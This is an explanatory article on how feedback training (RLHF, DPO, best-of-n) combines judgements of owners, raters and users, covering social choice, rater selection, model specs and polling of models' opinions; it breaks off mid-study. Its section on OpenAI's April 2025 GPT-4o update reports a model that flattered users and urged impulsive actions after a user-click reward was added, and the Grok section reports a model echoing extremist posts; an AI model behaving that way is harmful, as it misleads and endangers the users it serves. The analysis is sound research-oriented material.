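# Whose preferences aligned AI models reflect: how feedback training combines the judgements of owners, raters and users

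## How do many people's judgements become one model's behaviour?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model is fluent but awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. To get an assistant that answers the question and stops, companies train the model further on people's judgements of its outputs. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback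 (RLHF).

Feedback training produces a single model from the judgements of people who disagree with one another. Three groups influence the result. The owner is the company that trains the model and sets its guidelines, filters and training data. Raters are people the owner pays or recruits to compare outputs. Users are people who use the released model, and their clicks, votes or shares may also be used in training. All users together make up the public.

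RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check without human judgement. RLHF covers the rest, largely style and preferences that are hard to measure, where people can disagree without either side being wrong.

### From a comparison to a policy

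In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as a method in which people set the objective through their feedback during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how little human time this can take. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach the robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to describe with a formula.

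The standard version for language models is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The owner first fine-tunes a pretrained model on example answers, and the later steps build on that model. It produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them rank between four and nine outputs at a time, and split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

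The owner then fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that returns one number, a score, for each output. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

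Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will pick each one half the time. If one response scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that raters will pick it 73% of the time, and a 3-point gap raises that to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

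Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 raters choose output A over output B for the same prompt, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, because that gap predicts a 70% chance of choosing A. Real reward models also have to extrapolate, since raters see a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and outputs and are themselves a small sample of the people who will use the AI model.

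In the last step the owner trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. It helps here to regard the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is than under the base model, and it is zero when nothing has changed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. Scores are trustworthy only for outputs like those the raters saw, and without the penalty the policy may give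 one high-scoring answer over and over.

The number β is the optimisation strength, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. This follows *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Many papers, including those by Rafailov and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the optimisation strength. A large β in one paper can therefore correspond to a small β in another.

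The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training reweights what the base model already says. It multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows with the score, and an output that the base model would never produce stays at zero however much raters would have liked it.

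In the two-output example, the result depends heavily on β. If the base model produces A and B equally often, the trained policy gives A 70% of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters' split. At β = 5, the same 70 votes lead it to give A about 98.6% of the time. The base model's starting probabilities also matter. If it had produced A only once in a hundred tries, β = 5 would raise A to just 41%. These figures describe the ideal optimum. Real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, and at best approximates that optimum.

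### Direct optimisation, filtering and AI judges

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the best policy around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + c$$

The constant c is the same for every output to a given prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps between scores, c drops out, leaving a prediction of raters' choices from the policy alone. The owner can then adjust the policy directly until it predicts the recorded choices well. DPO still relies on the raters' judgement, makes the same assumption about how they choose, and aims at the same optimum. But it can change whose judgement is used, because it works from a fixed batch of comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues expect developers to reuse public datasets. The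 raters may then have worked for someone else and compared another model's outputs.

Filtering is cruder and very common. In best-of-n sampling, the model drafts n outputs, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) analyses this procedure under the simplifying assumption that no two outputs tie. The kept output outscores a fresh draw from the base model with probability n/(n+1), which is two thirds for n = 2 and 91% for n = 10. The procedure multiplies each output's base probability by n·Qⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of the base model's outputs that score lower, so this too is a reweighting, by rank instead of by score. Owners often use the kept outputs as training data, a method called rejection sampling. For Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd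 of Models* (2024), Meta typically drew 10 to 30 outputs per prompt from its latest model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters' judgement enters here indirectly, through the reward model. The same arithmetic applies when a user picks a favourite among several drafts, with the user's own judgement as the score.

A third variant replaces some of the raters with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had the model compare pairs of outputs using about ten written principles, then fitted a preference model (their name for a reward model) to its choices. They did this only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. The judgements about harm came from the researchers, who by their own account selected the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and from the model's interpretation of those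 principles. Any disagreement about harm becomes a disagreement about how to draft the principles and which should take priority when two conflict.

### Why disagreement turns fitting into voting

Ouyang and colleagues report that any two of the InstructGPT training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Early work attributed such disagreement to mistakes by raters. Christiano and colleagues built into their model a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people still make some errors even when one option is plainly better. The Bradley-Terry model similarly assumes, for all choices, that each output has one true score and that every rater perceives it with some noise, so a judgement that goes against the majority is treated as noise.

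This is reasonable for many comparisons. If one summary garbles the article and the other doesn't, a rater who prefers the garbled one has probably misread something. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

Pooling raters' choices goes wrong when the raters really disagree. The 100 choices in the earlier example, 70 for A and 30 for B, could come from people who all find A slightly better but sometimes misjudge, or from 70 people who would always pick A and 30 who would always pick B. The fitted gap is 0.85 either way, because the training loss doesn't depend on who made each choice. In the first case, a model that always answers A gives everyone what they want, and raising β is harmless. In the second, the same model gives 30 of the 100 people the answer they like less. Asking each rater the same question several times would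 distinguish the two cases, but the standard method doesn't use that information.

So once the raters really differ, estimating a score amounts to holding an election. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call it a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". The field that studies elections in this general sense is social choice theory, and a small example of theirs introduces most of the vocabulary. Let 23 raters each rank three outputs to the same prompt:

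| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A table like this, listing everyone's ranking, is called a preference profile. In a majority comparison, we count how many raters prefer each of two outputs, ignoring the third. Here A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Social choice theorists call this circular result a Condorcet cycle. Each of the 23 raters has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined.

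A Condorcet winner is an output that beats every other output in majority comparisons. This profile has none, but if just one of the four raters in the top row swapped A and B, B would beat A by 12 to 11 and become the Condorcet winner.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes a profile and returns a collective ranking, a choice, or a distribution over options. Sensible rules disagree on this one:

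- Borda count gives an output two points for each first place and one for each second. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the order is C, B, A.
- Instant runoff removes the output with the fewest first places, which is C with six. A then beats B by 12 to 11, and the order is A, B, C.
- Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the circle, A's one-vote win over B. What remains puts B above C and C above A.

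Each output comes first under a different rule, even though the raters' preferences are the same, so a developer can't follow the instruction "do what the raters prefer" without first choosing a rule. A reward model also puts the outputs in a single order, because it gives each one a numerical score. Scores can't form a cycle, so fitting the model breaks the cycle in the raters' combined preferences somewhere. In an idealised case, the model ranks outputs as Borda count does, a result that Halpern and colleagues trace back through several rediscoveries.

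### One pass and the loop

In a one-pass pipeline, judgement flows in one direction:

*owner's guidelines and prompts → base model's outputs → raters' comparisons → reward model → trained policy → users*

The owner is involved at the start and at several later points, since it also hires the raters and sets β. Raters decide which outputs count as better. Users mostly receive the result, though they may have some influence through the prompts. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from customers trying out earlier versions, and raters had to guess what each customer had meant.

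Ouyang and colleagues already remarked that an owner could repeat the comparing and training indefinitely, and owners now do. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta fitted better reward models as new batches of comparisons came in and used them to train successive versions of the model. Repetition turns the pipeline into a retraining loop:

*current model's outputs → selection by raters, users or a reward model → owner's filters → training data → next model → its outputs, and round again*

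The base model in the formula is now the model that earlier rounds produced, so each new selection multiplies probabilities that earlier selections have shifted.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in a commercial product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta went through 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and September 2025. As owner, it set the goal of user engagement and filtered the conversations that went back into training, for instance by capping any one character at 3% of them. Trained annotators (the raters) ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and Meta fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to the rankings. Users' conversations supplied the prompts, and their behaviour was used to train other models to predict whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes or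 give a thumbs-up. Meta treated the annotators' preferences as the main signal because it found user behaviour noisy, and in the end it used those two predictions only to help select training data.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised engagement in week-long controlled tests, with gains of up to 19.4% on its measure of engagement depth. The tests are good evidence that the loop moves a deployed model towards the goal its owner picked. They don't show that users would have picked the same goal, since people can keep chatting for reasons they would not defend.

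## Who supplies the judgements, and who decides how they count?

The owner's decisions determine how raters' choices affect the model. The owner picks the prompts, hires and screens the raters, and writes their instructions. After collecting the comparisons, it decides how to treat disagreement, how much weight to give the resulting score relative to other signals, and whether to release the trained model. OpenAI's description of InstructGPT is now four years old, but it covers the earlier of these decisions in detail.

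### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT raters

At first, customers rarely sent OpenAI the kind of instructions it wanted to train its models on, so raters wrote the earliest prompts. Customers later supplied about 80% of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model, with a cap of 200 per account. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's own networks. About 96% of the data was in English.

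The researchers screened candidates for the rating work by comparing their answers with the researchers' own on two tasks, flagging sensitive content and ranking outputs by quality. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement on both. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about topics and groups because it wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire on demographic criteria. The researchers described the final selection as subjective. Of the nineteen raters who later answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

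The instructions given to raters could reverse a ranking. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. A conscientious rater comparing answers to a dangerous request might therefore have ranked the compliant one higher during training and the cautious one higher during evaluation, even if their own views hadn't changed. Instructions can also have side effects. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility.

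To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so for most prompts it could not tell whether a second rater would have disagreed. It did check whether the model suited people outside the team. A separate group of raters, who had taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the training raters predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. So the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals. But both groups of raters came from the same suppliers, and the comparison with GPT-3 was easy to agree on, so these results are weak evidence about the wider public. Researchers have since compared the public's views with models' answers directly.

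Ouyang and colleagues write that their training aligns the model to the raters' preferences, but also that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They note that the customers who supplied the prompts may want things that their own users don't, such as more time spent on a platform. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

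### What raters are for

OpenAI's test counted disagreement with the researchers against a candidate. Whether that is a sensible way to hire depends on what raters are supposed to contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities:

- *Extension*: raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for.
- *Evidence*: raters tell the designers something they don't know, either a fact (is this dosage correct?) or what a community thinks (do people find this word offensive?).
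- *Authority*: raters are entitled to decide, because they are a fair sample of the people affected and the owner has agreed to be bound by them. Coyne compares them to a small legislature.

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters choose output A and 30 choose B. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the designers can compare the two outputs themselves and decide which is better, even if they choose B. When they don't have time, the majority's choice is usually good enough, and the dissenting votes count as errors. An owner may reasonably drop raters who make too many errors.

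If the raters supply evidence about a fact, there is a good argument for taking the majority's answer. If each rater is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. The argument fails if raters share a misconception, and expertise may matter more than the number of raters. But if the raters supply evidence about what a community thinks, a 70–30 split in their answers is itself the finding. Coyne argues that the owner should then pass the proportion on to the reward model and not treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality.

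Under the authority model, the split raises a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, partly because people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. But if the same 30% of raters hold a minority view on every prompt about religion, for example, they never get that chance. Coyne allows that such a group's judgements may deserve extra weight.

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, because of the screening test and the researchers' statement. Anthropic's early RLHF work, from the same year, fits the evidence model better because the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a method that predicts how each rater would label an item and lets a developer specify which groups should decide, and in what proportions. That reading seems generous, since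 the developer still picks the jury.

Mixing the roles causes problems. An owner that wants raters to represent a community defeats its own purpose if it removes those who disagree with its researchers. Vague instructions have a similar effect. OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, so one rater might have guessed at company policy while another followed her own conscience. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why agreement among raters is generally low. A company that presents its raters as independent while training them to copy its staff can also appear to share the blame for bad outputs with people who had little say in them.

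Coyne recommends splitting up the work. The owner would decide matters of style, experts would judge facts, a representative sample would report what counts as offensive, and a body with real authority would settle how the model handles political controversy. This would cost more than a single pipeline, and Coyne admits that someone would still have to decide how much each score counts when the scores conflict.

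### Does a rating report a preference?

All of these roles presuppose that raters have stable judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that they generally do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. The study looks for the same behaviour in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100.

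In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no preference to report, and another 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could fairly call either balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases and rest on the researchers' interpretation.

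Raters' scores also varied with wording. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

To see how this could affect training data, the study compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random batches of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared opinion, the two averages should have been about equal. The study reports that removing the less consistent half flips the majority verdict of harmful or not harmful on 18.6%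 of prompts.

The 18.6% figure may be too high. In a simulation with five randomly drawn raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when all five came from the steadier half, and on 11 when all five came from the less steady half. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 prompts, comes close to 18.6%. The effect of screening alone may be nearer 11% (17 prompts), which would still be large for a choice that owners seldom discuss.

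Screening raters for consistency may also remove real dissent. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that it may discard valid judgements, and they leave open whether it would improve a reward model. Their measure of consistency adds to the concern. For example, one rater might score four privacy prompts 90, 90, 95 and 95, while another scores them 20, 40, 80 and 95 because she thinks the first two are harmless. The second rater might give exactly the same scores next month, but she counts as less consistent because her scores vary more within the theme, unless they also vary more elsewhere. The screen could therefore remove raters who distinguish between prompts while keeping those who condemn them all.

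Age, income, politics and similar traits barely predicted inconsistency in the study, so screening out inconsistent raters need not exclude any demographic group. It would still shift the verdicts, because those raters were more permissive on average.

Showing raters a few of the same items twice is a better test, because a rater who consistently disagrees with the others can still pass it. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They also suggest letting raters answer "unsure", and giving inconsistent ratings less weight instead of deleting them. None of these measures detects raters who consistently answer different questions, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" and another who always takes it to mean "informative".

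### When users' votes entered the reward

By 2025 OpenAI was training ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and in line with company guidelines, and whether users liked it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

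OpenAI said the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The primary signal scores a frank answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the signal from clicks scores them 0 and 3. If clicks count for a tenth as much as the primary signal, the frank answer wins 2 to 1.3. If they count for half as much, the flattering answer wins 2.5 to 2. The result changes because the owner changed the weights, even though every rater and user has the same opinion in both cases.

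It is unclear how much the clicks were to blame. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. The company reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the new signal, although it said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The release decision is better documented. The new model did well in standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it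 began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later committed to blocking future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated its users as a source of evidence. Their approval helped get the update released and their later reactions helped get it withdrawn, but the company made both decisions. This arrangement probably served users well, since a click made seconds after reading a flattering answer is poor evidence of what someone would want on reflection. But it also lets an owner set aside what users appear to want whenever it judges them mistaken, so users have to rely on that judgement being good.

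### Control without raters: Grok

An owner can change a model's behaviour within hours by editing its system prompt, without new comparisons or retraining. Two public incidents at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, showed this in 2025. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that in the early hours of 14 May someone had bypassed its review process and altered the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and started to publish Grok's system prompts.

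In July xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. xAI deleted the line and apologised. It attributed the episode to an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok prone to echoing the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

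These explanations come from xAI, and outsiders could check little beyond the published prompts. If they are right, a few lines of text or code could override whatever feedback training had taught Grok, so the incidents provide no evidence of what its raters preferred.

### Written rankings of authority

Owners have begun to write down whose instructions should prevail. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revises regularly. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The top levels, "root" and "system", hold a fairly small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override. Instructions from developers who build products on the model rank next, followed by users' instructions and then by defaults that users can change. The model should therefore write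 a comic insult if a user asks for one, despite a default policy against abuse, but it should not help a user with a bomb. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also ranks three parties by how much Claude should trust them: Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on the model), then users. The order is not strict. For instance, an operator can narrow what Claude will do, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously unethical.

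These documents make an owner's choices easier to inspect and criticise, but they don't limit the owner much. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi observed of an earlier edition that whoever holds the top level can change all the other rules. Both companies have consulted members of the public about their principles, but each decides what to adopt. Raters have no level in either ranking.

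A written rule also does not guarantee that training will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI still released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI said that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

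## Whose views do trained models express?

OpenAI could describe the people who rated InstructGPT's outputs, but that description doesn't show whose views the trained model ended up expressing. To find out, researchers have to compare models' answers with the public's. An early attempt came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*

### Giving a model an opinion poll

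Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in surveys by Pew Research, an American polling organisation, on subjects such as guns, privacy and religion. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

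Most of the questions have ordered answers, running for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers therefore measured how many steps along the scale, on average, probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This is the Wasserstein distance, W. For a question with N answers,

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible mismatch. Suppose 40% of the public choose answer A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. A model that always answers A has W = 1 and scores 0.67. A model that picks at random has W = 0.5 and scores 0.83. Random guessing beats the most popular answer here because the score depends on how spread out the answers are as well as on which way they lean.

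Every one of the 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the models did. The base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. The OpenAI models with further training on human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. The alignment scores of two OpenAI models show the change:

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
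|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model is further from all of these groups, including liberals, even though people often cite this result as evidence that feedback training made models liberal. It moved away from liberals the least. Santurkar and colleagues attribute much of the drop in similarity to the model typically putting more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among Democrats. Strong optimisation can have this effect, as in the earlier example where a 70–30 split among raters became a 98.6% chance of giving the majority's answer.

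The scoring also overrates models with no clear view. OpenAI's ada, the smallest base model in the test, scored higher than the other eight with every ideological and income group, probably more because it spread its answers evenly than because it modelled American opinion well.

These OpenAI models did tilt left, but the tilt was not universal. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, and even text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resembled the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They declined to conclude that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI had not published who rated outputs for its commercial models. One of their results also counts against explaining the models' views by the raters alone. People over 65 were almost absent among the InstructGPT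 raters and matched the feedback-trained models poorly, but they also poorly matched the base models, which were trained without raters.

### How far to trust the poll

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with reworded prompts and reordered answers, and report that the results held. Later researchers have disagreed about how much such polls can show. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values, describes three conflicting findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' choices moved towards random after correcting for their tendency to favour certain answer positions and labels. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings became stronger when models could answer freely. Moore and colleagues found that fixed-choice and free answers were fairly consistent with each other. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell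 tested three assumptions behind the surveys: that a model's cultural leaning is stable when the test changes, that its leaning on a few issues predicts its leaning on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it answer as a member of a given culture. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations on all three counts.

The language of a poll also affects the views that models express. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test in which eight models had to choose between two options in each of 18 dilemmas. Translating the dilemmas into English moved the models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and reversed between two and six choices. The order of the two Anthropic models being compared did not change. Polls may therefore be better for comparing models than for establishing what any one of them "thinks".

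Some mismatches between models' answers and people's views persist when the question format changes. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports on a recent model, GPT-6-sol, that was asked to play many different citizens. When the simulated citizens had to choose between two positions, their answers differed from the real population's by an average of 29 percentage points over seven questions. The gap was 31 points with the original questionnaire, which offered more options, and 33 with the options shuffled. On housing, 98.8% of the simulated citizens put a dedicated supply of homes among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real people. Wording can't fully explain a gap that large, although a model may answer differently when playing a citizen than when speaking as itself.

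A model that gives middling answers for every country will seem best aligned with whichever country's survey results are in the middle, even if it has learned nothing particular about that country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with survey data on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for all the countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale.

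### What people prefer and what models offer

Feedback training uses people's choices between outputs rather than the opinions that polls measure. Two large public datasets record such choices and who made them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people who talked to 21 models about subjects they chose, often ones that mattered to them or divided their community. The participants scored the replies from 1 to 100, with no guidelines on what counted as a good one. The second dataset, Community Alignment, comes from a team led by researchers at Meta, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

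| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Neither dataset is representative of the world's population. PRISM includes samples matched to the British and American censuses, but as a whole it leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. In Community Alignment, 2,215 of the raters form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

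The PRISM participants agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and answers spread across the whole scale. But because each person wrote their own prompts, PRISM can't show how often two people would choose different replies to the same prompt.

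Zhang and colleagues measured that directly in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries as Community Alignment. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four replies. Three of the replies expressed different values: one leaned towards one end of a scale, one leaned towards the other, and one was balanced. The two main scales come from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression").

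In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly towards each corner. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts freely in English and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. Nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

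Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English replies align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people whose score on each of the two scales was at least as high as the lowest score of any model. It does not measure how often a model gives people the reply they want. Because so many people score near the middle, a slightly different cut-off could change the percentage considerably, so it is less secure than the finding that models occupy one corner while people occupy all four.

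The narrow range also limits what raters can teach a model. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some raters would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every draft is secular, their choices can't show this difference. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets contained one that leaned traditional, compared with 60% when they asked the model to write four replies representing diverse values.

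To see whether this mattered for training, they took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o pick whichever reply better fitted a chosen value, as a perfectly single-minded rater might. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies barely moved towards the value, with win rates against the untuned model close to chance. With the deliberately varied replies, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. So hiring a more diverse group of raters may change little if the owner shows them near-identical outputs. (Sameness across models is a larger subject, which a later section covers.)

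### Raters, owner or base text?

If a finished model leans one way, the cause could be its raters' views, the owner's instructions and choice of data, or its pretraining text. Researchers can't separate these causes by polling the model, but they can with a training experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied who did the rating by recruiting 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, from a shared pool of 1,761 prompt-reply pairs. They scored qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness on a five-point scale. When several people rated the same reply, their scores differed about 85% of the time. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally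 aware than liberals did.

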